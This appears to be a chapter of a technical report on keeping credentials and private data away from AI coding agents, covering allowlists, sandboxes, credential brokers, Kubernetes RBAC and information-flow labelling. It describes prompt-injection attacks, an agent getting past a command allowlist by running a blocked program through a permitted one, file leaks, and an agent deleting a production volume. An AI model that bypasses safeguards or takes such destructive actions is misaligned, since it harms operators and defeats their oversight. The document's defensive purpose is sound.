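Allowlists of commands were less effective, cutting the attack success rate from 98.1% to 50.0% across six harnesses. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it through another program that the list permitted. The benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance, so an attack adapted to a particular denylist would probably succeed more than 1.3% of the time. The results also depend on the model, and a more cautious one than GLM-5.2 might have ignored more of the harmful steps.

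### What a denial costs in ordinary work

Instructions add little to the cost of running an agent. Dhuri's rules file added about 3 cents to a three-step Claude Code job that cost 78 cents. The bigger problem is that an agent can misread the instructions, as Codex CLI did, and the mistake may go unnoticed because the agent reports success.

A permission rule takes little time to check, but somebody has to write it correctly and keep it up to date. It can also block more than its author intended. In Claude Code, a rule against reading `.env` stops the file tools from editing it as well, so the developer has to add new settings by hand.

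Sandboxes take more setup. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. On some Linux systems, the security program AppArmor blocks the kernel feature that Codex CLI's sandbox needs. OpenAI suggests loading a suitable AppArmor profile or, if that fails, turning off the restriction. Turning it off weakens a protection for every program on the machine, so it is a poor choice on a computer that holds valuable credentials.

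Joshi measured a delay of tens of milliseconds per command in a running sandbox, and a long list of rules added about 14 more. Few users would notice either delay. A program that starts its own sandbox may fail inside another one, and Joshi suggests rerunning it outside with the user's approval, which adds a prompt. Path restrictions can also increase the amount of text an agent sends to the model. In Zhu and colleagues' path restriction tasks, gptme's total rose from 180 million to 602 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), while Claude Code's fell by 18%.

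For the frontend problem, the biggest drawback of fully enforcing a denial is that kubectl stops working. Turning the sandbox off restores kubectl but lets test scripts read the token again.

The operator can avoid part of this dilemma by copying the `developer` entry into a separate kubeconfig outside the denied folder and setting `KUBECONFIG` to that file. The sandbox can then hide the production token while kubectl works. The agent can still read the development key, which is acceptable for a cluster with invented data and limited permissions. If the task needs production access, changing which files are readable is not enough, because the agent's other commands run with the same rights as kubectl and can read any file it can. A component outside the sandbox then has to hold the credential and use it for the agent.

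## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

Suppose the frontend also starts failing on the production cluster, where the operator works with an administrator's kubeconfig. Hiding the file from the agent stops kubectl from working, but leaving it readable lets the agent copy the credential. File permissions can't let the agent use the credential without reading it, because a program normally has to read a token before it can send it to the cluster.

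ssh-agent already lets programs log in with an SSH key they have no permission to read. A *credential broker* does the same for tokens and passwords by holding the credential and using it on the AI agent's behalf without showing it.

### How a broker handles a request

Say the agent wants the log of a crashing frontend pod.

1. The agent sends the broker a request that names the cluster, the pod and the action. The request contains no credential.
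2. The broker identifies the caller, checks the request against its policy, and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.
3. The broker attaches the credential inside its own process and sends the request to the cluster.
4. The cluster returns the log to the broker, which removes any credentials it recognises and passes the rest to the agent.

For deployments that need extra protection, Anthropic suggests a simple setup in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds the API key to each request. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a proxy for agents in healthcare. An audit had found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account could read, and in `.env` files. The proxy now holds the credentials in a separate container beside each agent. A hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy, but the proxy limits their destination, frequency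 and size.

The broker has to run where the agent can't read its files or memory. If it runs under the operator's account and the agent has no sandbox, the agent can open the broker's credential file as easily as the kubeconfig.

Some products with similar names hand over the credential itself. Help Net Security's *1Password Credential Broker reduces secret sprawl through identity-based credential delivery* (2026) describes one that verifies the identity of an automated GitHub workflow and then sends it the credential. This saves a team from storing copies in many places, but the workflow can read the credential. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* covers another 1Password product, for Codex, which passes the secret to an approved program at runtime and keeps it out of the model's context. If that program prints its settings, the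 secret could still end up in the context.

| Arrangement | Who receives the credential |
|---|---|
| Readable kubeconfig | The agent and every program it starts |
| 1Password Credential Broker | The workflow that requested it |
| 1Password with Codex | An approved program, while it runs |
| Broker as described above | Only the broker and the destination service |

According to *Kong launches Token Vault to secure AI agent access* (Mitchell, 2026), Kong's product uses credentials at runtime without handing them to the agent, and became generally available in November 2026.

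### Why a general proxy is too permissive

A proxy that adds a key to any request lets the agent choose where the request goes and what it contains. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that restricts both. The agent first asks for permission to perform one kind of action. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a *handle*, a reference that works only in that session, expires, and permits a limited number of calls. Each call also carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp to prevent anyone from recording a valid call and sending it again.

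For web requests, the broker checks the method, host and path, then the size and headers, and finally whether the body has the permitted structure. It rejects any login header the agent supplies and adds the real credential only after all these checks pass.

Jin and colleagues are stricter with SSH. They do not let the agent use a signing socket like ssh-agent's, because the agent could then log in wherever the key works. Their broker runs the remote command itself. It accepts only approved hosts and command patterns, limits the length of the output, and checks the server's identity against a stored copy to detect a redirected connection. Existing tools that rely on ssh-agent would need changes.

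### A weaker credential for the frontend

If a broker holds an administrator's credential, any mistake in the broker's policy could be disastrous. The operator can limit the damage by giving the broker a credential with very few permissions.

Kubernetes controls permissions through *role-based access control* (RBAC). A *role* lists operations on kinds of objects, and a *role binding* grants the role to an identity. The cluster refuses whatever no role grants, so RBAC works as an allowlist. For the frontend problem, the operator creates a service account called `agent-diagnosis` and gives it this role:

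```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: read-for-diagnosis
  namespace: frontend
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-diagnosis
  namespace: frontend
subjects:
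- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: agent-diagnosis
  namespace: frontend
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: read-for-diagnosis
```

`get` fetches one object, `list` fetches all objects of a kind, and `watch` reports changes to them. The role applies only to the `frontend` namespace and allows no changes there.

The operator then requests a token for the service account with `kubectl create token`. These tokens last one hour by default, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, so one stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average. By contrast, most of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked four years later.

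Kubernetes has no command that cancels one of these tokens early. But the operator can bind the token to an object in the cluster when creating the token, then delete that object to make the cluster stop accepting it. Other services that check the token offline will still accept it until it expires.

This role lets the agent make a useful diagnosis. The list of pods shows that the frontend container has restarted 14 times, and the events show that the cluster is waiting longer between restarts because the container keeps exiting. The log from the last attempt shows that the database rejected the password. The pod's definition names the Secret object that supplies this password but doesn't contain its value, so the agent can tell the operator which Secret to check without reading it. The operator then corrects the password, which requires permissions that this role doesn't include.

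The operator could put the token in a kubeconfig for the agent. The agent could copy the token, but the copy would give an hour's read access to one namespace, not control of the production cluster. That may be enough protection for many teams.

To hide the token as well, the operator can use a basic broker that comes with Kubernetes. The command, documented in Kubernetes' *kubectl proxy*, listens on a local port (8001 by default) and forwards requests to the cluster with the operator's chosen credential. If the operator runs it outside the sandbox, the agent's kubeconfig needs only the local address. The sandbox has to permit that connection, and other programs on the machine can use the port too.

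The proxy's default filter blocks only `exec`, which runs commands in a container, and `attach`, which connects to a running one. If the proxy uses an administrator's kubeconfig, the agent could still delete the frontend or read every password in the cluster. The manual's example of a stricter filter rejects three methods that create or change objects, but not the one that deletes them. It's safer to rely on the service account's role, which the cluster enforces however a request arrives.

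### Reading Secrets without opening a file

The Secret in the example is stored in the cluster's database. When an agent runs `kubectl get secret`, the only credential file it opens on the laptop is the kubeconfig, so a path rule can't match the Secret, but the password still enters the agent's context. Kubernetes only encodes Secret values in base64 and stores them unencrypted unless an administrator turns on encryption.

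An agent with `list` or `watch` permission on Secrets can read every password in the namespace, even without `get`. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that the response to a list request can include the Secrets' contents, and that `watch` reveals them as well. This is easy to miss because `kubectl get secrets` usually prints a table of names and types. A US Defense Department audit rule, reproduced in STIG View's *Kubernetes must limit Secret access on a need-to-know basis*, treats `get`, `list` and `watch` as read access and requires a documented reason for each account that has them.

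Several permissions give access to credentials without mentioning Secrets:

| Permission | How it exposes credentials |
|---|---|
| Create pods or deployments | A new pod can load any Secret in the namespace and run as any of its service accounts |
| Run commands in a pod (`pods/exec`) | The commands can read whatever Secrets the container has loaded |
| Create tokens for service accounts | The agent can log in as another identity |
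| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | It permits commands in every pod on the machine, and bypasses the audit log |

An operator who grants every `get` permission, believing it is read-only, would therefore give the agent much more than read access. The safest approach is to name each kind of object, as the role above does, and then check that `kubectl auth can-i list secrets` returns "no" for the agent's identity.

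Even that role leaves some credentials readable. A developer may have typed a password into a pod's definition instead of referring to a Secret, and anyone who can read the pod can read the password. Logs are a bigger problem because they contain whatever the application prints. If the frontend reports a failed login by printing its full database address, password included, an agent needs only permission to read logs to see the password. Kubernetes guidance is to keep secrets out of logs, but the cluster can't enforce this.

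A broker can scan the log before returning it, but, like any secret scanner, it can miss a password that a person chose. Removing the line that prints the password and changing the password is more reliable.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines these measures in a design for agents that run inside a cluster. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent's pods have no network route to the cluster's control interface. They send every tool call to a *gateway*, which applies the policy and forwards permitted calls to tool servers. Only the tool servers hold credentials for the cluster.

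The sixth of the design's seven layers covers data and secrets. Tool servers fetch credentials from a secret manager and never include them in their output. Podala Narasimha writes, "An agent that never sees a secret cannot be induced to leak it." His log tools also remove tokens, keys and personal data before they return anything. This protects the original files from the hosted model's provider as well as from an attacker.

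RBAC can allow or forbid changing the number of copies of an application, but it can't allow five copies and forbid zero. The gateway can, because its policy covers the arguments of a call. The published example works like this:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read objects, logs or metrics in the agent's own namespaces | Allow |
| Propose a change in an approved code repository | Allow, because a person reviews it before it takes effect |
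| Restart an application in one of the agent's production namespaces | Wait for a person's approval |
| Reduce an application to zero copies | Deny |
| Do anything in another namespace | Deny |

When a call needs approval, the gateway shows a human reviewer the requester's identity, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. The approval expires and covers only that call, so the agent can't use it for a different one.

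A team that copies the policy would need to adjust it. The paper's table of permissions lets agents change applications in development without asking, but the example policy has no rule for this. It therefore refuses those changes, which is a safe error. A second error removes a protection that the cluster is supposed to provide if the gateway fails. The cluster applies its own set of rules, but the published version checks only requests from identities in the `agents` namespace. The tool servers, which make the changes in this design, run in a different namespace, so their requests are not checked. The fix is to add the tool servers' identities to the rules, as the paper recommends elsewhere.

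Podala Narasimha tested none of this. His evaluation is a table that matches ten threats to the layers, plus four imagined attacks that he reasons through. He reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, but lists the experiments that would supply them. One would disable the layers above each enforcement point and check whether that point alone prevents the harm. This test might well have caught the namespace problem.

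### Two tests of brokers

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a working product, Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they ran the test in their own account on 27 September 2026.

The vault stores each service's address and credential as a *connector*. Code that the agent runs can name a connector but doesn't receive the credential. The vault adds the credential to requests sent to the connector's own address. The researchers ran 16 checks with two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

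A request sent through the GitHub connector without a credential returned a logged-in identity, so the vault must have added the credential. The researchers then looked for credentials where the agent's code might find them, and found none in 20 environment variables or 12 common file locations. Three websites that echo back what they receive showed none either. OpenAI's service, which was not the connector's address, rejected a request for lack of a login, and neither of two cloud metadata endpoints responded.

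All 16 checks passed, but the FRED connector failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a header and FRED expects it in the request URL. The researchers report this as a negative result, and it doesn't lower the score because they counted security separately from whether a connector worked. The failure does weaken the other FRED findings. The key never logged in to anything, so its absence elsewhere is weak evidence of how well the vault confines a working key. The researchers' search for token formats also relied on distinctive prefixes, which FRED keys lack.

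The GitHub result is good evidence that this separation can work in practice. The researchers didn't test the vault against prompt injection, redirected requests or a compromised destination, so the result doesn't show how well it resists attack.

They also used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales of 1 to 5. The score for finding a credential in the agent's environment fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can still delete a repository using a vaulted token that permits it. The largest reduction, from 25 to 4, was for users who paste a secret into a prompt. That seems optimistic, because a vault helps only if people stop pasting secrets.

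Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent its credentials directly. When a prompt asked for the API key, both of those set-ups revealed it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. The published margins of error imply about 100 trials per case. In the SSH version of the test, none of the three set-ups leaked the key, so that version shows no difference between them.

They also tried to make each system use a credential on a forbidden host or path, or for a forbidden command. Every attempt failed, against both CapSeal and the unprotected set-ups, so the experiment shows that the broker kept a key out of the output but not whether it prevents misuse. In tests on local servers with no model involved, CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

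Independent evidence is scarce. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed the field in July and found only two papers on how agents obtain limited, revocable credentials. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent systems still have no standard way to handle secrets.

### Keys that stay in hardware

A vault or broker usually still holds a token that works for anyone who steals it. Ganesan proposes replacing such tokens with keys that never leave a security chip. He bases this on the *passkey*, a login key that a person's device holds and uses after the person confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. Agents can't use passkeys because a person must confirm each login.

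In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the Agent Authenticator creates a different key for each service. When the agent logs in, the service sends a random challenge, and a chip signs it with that service's key. The service then issues a short-lived token that is useless without the key. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, and the model can't change it. Injected text could still send the agent to an attacker's server, but the agent would have no key for that address.

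A person signs a *mandate* in advance with a passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and an expiry date. Riskier actions need a fresh signature each time.

Ganesan has not built or tested the full system. Based on his reading of incident reports, he judges that it would have blocked three of the five incidents he examines and contained the other two. The chip protects the key from copying, but he acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so malicious code on the same machine might get one.

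Adoption would also be slow. In an analysis that Ganesan cites, 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access. Until more services accept other kinds of login, a broker will often have to hold an ordinary token.

### Harmful requests that the broker permits

None of this stops an agent from making a harmful request that the broker's policy permits. If a broker had held PocketOS's Railway token, the agent would never have seen it, but the broker would still have deleted the production volume if its policy allowed any Railway request.

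Narrow permissions are the best answer because they don't depend on anyone noticing the problem. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted the volume, whatever the agent asked. But the service has to offer such a token, and the operator has to predict what the task needs. An agent with the diagnosis role, for example, can't restart the frontend even when a restart would end an outage.

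A short credential lifetime limits what a thief can do later, but it hardly constrains the agent during the session. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, well within the lifetime of a one-hour token.

Checks on arguments catch harm that somebody has described in advance. Podala Narasimha's rule forbids reducing the shop's checkout to zero copies. If the checkout needs 20 copies to handle its traffic, cutting it to one could be almost as bad, but the rule allows that once a person approves. The rule could set a higher minimum, but the right number depends on traffic. A sequence of calls can also do harm even when each call is acceptable. For example, an agent may respond to a database failure by repeatedly restarting the frontend, making the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker. He therefore limits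 how many changes an agent can make before a person has to take over.

A person's approval is the last defence against destructive actions. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so this defence is weak if requests are frequent. It should work better if routine reads are allowed automatically and people see only a few requests, each with a preview. No one has measured this for Kubernetes agents, and Ganesan says his own approval screens need user studies. Podala Narasimha would not let agents delete production applications even with approval at the gateway. He prefers that they propose changes through code review, which keeps a history and makes a bad change easier to reverse, though a reviewer can miss a subtle error.

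A broker that checks only the agent's permissions can become a confused deputy. Suppose a junior employee who may read logs but not restart anything asks the agent for a restart. The broker allows it because the agent has that right. Podala Narasimha proposes that each request carry the identities of both the employee and the agent, and that the tool server allow only what both may do.

Brokers also collect many credentials in one place, which makes them attractive to attackers. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's disclosure in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for applications on its platform. The company advised users to replace their credentials. The security claims of Jin and colleagues do not cover attackers with administrator rights on the broker's machine, because such attackers could read the credentials from memory.

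Permitted reads are the hardest requests to judge. When an agent is allowed to read production logs, its request may expose no credentials and give the broker no reason to refuse, yet still return customers' names and orders. The broker can record that it returned the log, but it can't detect whether the agent later uses another tool to copy a customer's address into a public bug report.

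## Tracking labels after data has been read

A production log might contain the line "payment failed: Maria Keller, 12 Mill Lane". Suppose the log has a restrictive label and the agent has permission to read it. Once the harness copies the line into the context, the agent can repeat the address in a summary, a memory file for later sessions, or a commit message. These copies have no label, so a harness that checks only the original file's label will let the agent publish them. They can also last a long time, like the passwords in Claude Code's saved approvals.

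*Information-flow control* attaches the label to the data instead of the place where it is stored. The harness labels data when the agent reads it, gives the same label to whatever the agent produces from it, and checks that label before letting anything out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with access control, which determines whether the agent may have the data but not what happens to the data afterwards.

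### Two rules from military computing

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for military computers that held information at several levels of secrecy. Every program and every file has a level, and two rules apply:

- A program may not read a file above its own level.
- A program may not write to a file below its own level.

The "no write down" rule stops a program with high clearance from copying a secret into a file that everyone can read. It applies whether the program is faulty or hostile, so it suits an agent that might be overeager or hijacked.

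A fixed level is awkward for an agent, because one task may need both public and confidential data. Many designs therefore let the label of the session change as the agent reads. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use a label with two parts: the set R of people who may receive the data, and a trust level t. When two pieces of data meet, their labels combine as follows:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

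When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to see both may see the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. The label can therefore become stricter during a session but never looser.

Suppose the operator, Dana, asks the agent to answer a public bug report about failed payments.

| Step | What the agent does | Who may receive the session's data | Trust |
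|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | Anyone | Low, because a stranger wrote it |
| 2 | Reads the production log | The operations team | Low |
| 3 | Saves a summary in a memory file | The operations team | Low |
| 4 | Tries to post the summary on the bug report | The operations team, so the harness refuses | Low |

The summary has the log's label however the agent words it, so the harness can refuse the post without detecting the address. A secret scanner would miss a paraphrase such as "the customer by the old mill".

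Step 3 is safe only if the harness stores the label with the memory file. Otherwise, the agent could read the summary in a later session and post it as unlabelled text. A commit needs a check before the agent pushes it to a public repository.

Checking a session's current label can miss a leak when a single tool call both reads and sends data. For example, one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so the check would find no problem. Their system instead works out the label that the call would produce and checks that label.

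### How everything becomes restricted

If the summary in step 4 said only "The payment service timed out", the harness would still block it, even though it contains nothing about customers. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often trace which inputs affect an output. But a language model processes its whole context together, so the safe assumption is that its output could depend on anything in that context. Every output therefore gets every label in the context, until the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this *label explosion*.

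A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an agent with one context makes n tool calls in random order, and b of them return restricted data. On average, the first of these comes at position (n + 1)/(b + 1). That call and all later ones have a restricted label, so their expected number is

n + 1 − (n + 1)/(b + 1) = (n + 1) × b/(b + 1)

In a task with 20 calls, one restricted result affects 10.5 calls on average, or 53%. Four restricted results affect 84% of the calls on average, and ten affect 95%. The agent can still read files and write to restricted places during the affected calls. Problems usually arise at the end of the task, when the agent tries to send its answer to someone.

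### Dividing the work between contexts

When several agents with separate contexts share the work, a restricted result affects only the agents that receive it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with invented tasks and no language model. It measures the share of tool calls that returned restricted data or ran with a restricted label.

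Direct links between agents worked best because messages did not restrict other agents by passing through them. With five agents and four restricted results in 20 calls, sending messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Adding agents lowered the share, but somebody has to monitor the links between them, and if every pair can communicate, the number of links grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving the restricted tools to a few specialised agents also helped in every arrangement.

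No arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need a way to lift labels. But their measure overstates the practical effect because it counts restricted calls that no policy would block. When ten of 20 calls return restricted data, the measure cannot fall below 50% under any design. The simulation is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how much work an agent would leave unfinished.

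A harness can also create a separate context only when the agent needs one. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, a temporary copy of the agent reads the restricted data and returns an answer in a fixed format. For the payment problem, the copy could choose among "timeout", "password rejected", "out of memory" and "other". The harness then discards the copy. The main agent never receives the log, so it can still post on the bug report.

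The fixed format doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because hostile text in the log can hijack the temporary agent and make it choose the wrong option. Somebody also has to predict the useful answers, since an unforeseen fault will come back as "other". Even a short answer reveals some information, up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits for a choice between four options. Many such answers could together reveal a secret, so the harness should limit how many questions the main agent can ask.

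Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs, with utility between 64.2% and 91%. These results depend on the policies written for the tests. The lead author works at Archestra, a vendor.

### Withholding values from the planning model

Another approach is to let a model plan the work without seeing the restricted values, which CaMeL and FIDES do in different ways. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the agent in both systems first writes code that would solve the task, and a security tool can then analyse where each value would go. For the bug report, the code might read the log, extract the cause and send it to Dana. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, FIDES can hide restrictive values from the planning model and let an isolated model process them.

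If the model makes its plan without reading the log, text in the log cannot change that plan. But some plans have to depend on the data. If the log shows a timeout, the agent should look at the network next, and if it shows a rejected password, the agent should check the database. The planning model has to either foresee both cases or receive some of the result, and receiving it brings the label problem back.

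Christodorescu and colleagues add that the approach assumes each tool has a clear meaning. A shell command is harder to analyse than a tool called "send report to operations".

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that does not rely on a trusted plan. It checks each action when the agent attempts it, but untrusted text may still change what the agent tries to do.

### Releasing data on purpose

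*Declassification* is a deliberate decision to let specific restricted data reach a less restricted place. For example, Dana could read the summary, see that it contains no customer data, and approve the post.

The approval should cover as little as possible. In *Agent libOS*, a release is valid once, for one agent, one recipient, one exact text and particular versions of the source data. Kravchenko and colleagues also tie each approval to one call and leave the session's label unchanged. An agent that edits the summary after Dana approves it has to ask again.

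The drawback is more questions, which add to approval fatigue. Kravchenko and colleagues describe another system, Prudentia, that shows the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The agent could then post its public reply before opening the log, if the reply doesn't depend on the log.

Software can approve some releases without a person. A redaction program can remove names and addresses and give the new version a looser label, but that label will be wrong if the program misses a name. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled part of the context influenced the output. It then asks a model to decide on the release, because influence alone does not establish harm. A customer's address, for example, may be what the user asked for. *SafeFlow* (2026) gives the model less power, letting it point to evidence but requiring the release to satisfy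 fixed conditions as well.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested FLOWSEAL, which combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. It labels records by their owner and source, and a program outside the agent's context intercepts every attempt to write or share. When a release needs a judgement about meaning, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. That model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to persuade it.

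With FLOWSEAL, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked across eight kinds of attack. It kept 72.4% utility on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences. This small difference suggests that tracking need not severely limit an agent's usefulness. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of scope, so a team would need another defence against it.

### SEAgent's labels and flow graph

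Labelling every piece of data takes a lot of work. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, describe a simpler system, SEAgent, which they published in January 2026. A developer gives each tool five labels, which stay the same however the agent uses the tool:

| Attribute | Possible values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | Whether the tool acts on the computer, an outside service or a device |
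| Action | Read, write, execute | What the tool does |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | How much harm the operation could do |
| Privacy | General, personal | Whether the output may contain sensitive personal information |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether the output may contain hostile text |

Ji and colleagues adapted their sensitivity scale from FIPS 199. Their privacy label draws on the GDPR's special categories, but they also count schedules and passwords as personal.

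While the agent works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph of the information flows. The user, agents, tools and databases are points in the graph. A tool call adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and a result adds an arrow back. Before a call runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a path that matches one of its policies. The policy against stealing personal data by email, with its variable renamed for clarity, is:

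```
Goal deny
Path tool:$Source -> * -> tool:send_email
Rule Source.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND Source.sensitivity=="HIGH"
```

The asterisk stands for any point in the graph, usually the agent. Suppose the agent reads Dana's calendar through a tool labeled "personal" and "high", then tries to send an email. The graph now contains a path from the calendar through the agent to the email tool, so SEAgent blocks the message, even if the agent has paraphrased the calendar entry.

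The recipient is essential in contextual integrity, but this policy doesn't check it, so it would block even a message to Dana's doctor confirming her appointment. The policy language also supports conditions on a tool's arguments, so the developer could add an exception for the clinic's address.

SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, so it works as a denylist of flows. The published algorithm also matches only paths of the same length as the pattern. If one agent read the calendar and passed the information to another agent that sent the email, the path would be longer and might need its own policy.

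### What SEAgent blocked

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results can contain hostile instructions. Without protection, 39.14% of the attacks succeeded overall, with rates from 10.42% in the travel tasks to 84.13% in the Slack tasks. None succeeded with SEAgent, and 0.82% succeeded with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another.

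The researchers tested how well SEAgent works "given proper labels". They labelled the 74 tools with a model's help and wrote policies for the kinds of attack they were testing. The 0% result is good evidence that SEAgent can enforce suitable labels and policies, but not that an ordinary team would write equally suitable ones. The researchers also assumed that agents overstep only when an outsider manipulates them, so they didn't test an overeager agent that finds and uses a token by itself.

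Blocking attacks is easier if a system also blocks legitimate work. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on benchmarks other than AgentDojo, but some of AgentDojo's ordinary office tasks would probably fail under their published labels and policies. For example, they label the tool that searches the address book "external", "unfiltered", "personal" and "high", so an agent that looked up a colleague's address could not then email that colleague.

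The false-alarm test used API-Bank, a benchmark with 214 tasks and 52 tools. SEAgent wrongly stopped two tasks, both of which needed at least three tools. The reported false-alarm rate for that group, 5.13%, corresponds to two tasks out of 39. In both tasks, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which had the label "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

Ji and colleagues would remove these false alarms by labelling Wikipedia "trusted". But anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so the label would also remove the protection against hostile text in them. A narrower fix would be to ask the user before the agent books an appointment after reading Wikipedia.

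SEAgent limits label explosion by clearing the context and the graph after each user request. When a new request arrives, a separate model selects the earlier results that seem relevant, and SEAgent restores them with their sources. This can reduce accuracy. With this memory system on, the agent got 68.29% of API-Bank's tool calls right on average, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, the share fell from 74.39% to 50%. The false-alarm test ran with the memory system off, so it didn't measure how often restored results would trigger a policy.

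### How well a model assigns the labels

Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model propose the labels and people correct them. To test this method, the model and the human annotators independently labelled 80 tools from another benchmark, InjecAgent. The researchers compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tools with matching labels, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

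| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 |
| Action | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 |
| Privacy | 0.87 |
| Integrity | 0.92 |
| Overall | 0.95 |

The model and the annotators disagreed about sensitivity on six tools, so about 92% of the labels matched. The kappa is lower because most of the tools were highly sensitive. Two annotators who often chose "high" would agree about 67% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.924 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674) = 0.77.

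These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the study didn't compare either set of labels with an independent answer. It also gives no error rate for the labels after correction. In five of the six sensitivity disagreements, the model's label was higher than the annotators'. The exception was a tool that opens web pages, which the model labeled "low" and the annotators labeled "moderate".

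Human correction can also introduce mistakes. The model labeled a terminal tool's output "personal", but the annotators chose "general", and Ji and colleagues used the annotators' label. The model's label seems more appropriate, because a terminal can print passwords, which count as personal under SEAgent's own criteria.

### One label for a whole terminal

Neither label works well for a coding agent, because the agent can use the same terminal to read a README and a kubeconfig. Suppose it reads one of these files and then sends an email. SEAgent's published policies would give these results:

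| Label on the terminal's output | After reading the README | After reading the kubeconfig |
|---|---|---|
| General | Email allowed | Email allowed, even with the production token in it |
| Personal | Email blocked | Email blocked |

If the label is "general", no policy matches and SEAgent allows the call by default. If the label is "personal", the email policy matches after any terminal command that returns a result, including one that prints today's date.

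A policy that inspects command arguments could treat commands containing `.kube` differently, but it would miss a test script that opens the kubeconfig itself. A policy that restricts only the email tool also leaves other ways to send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which Claude Code could leak a file through a network-testing command that it ran without approval.

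For file tools, the harness can choose a label from the path in each call. For a terminal, a team can restrict what the tool can reach until one label fits all of it. The team could offer two terminals with separate contexts. One, labeled "general", would run in a sandbox with no access to credentials or customer data. The other, labeled "personal", would be for sensitive work. The agent could email a summary of the README from the first context, and the kubeconfig's contents would stay in the second unless somebody approved their release.
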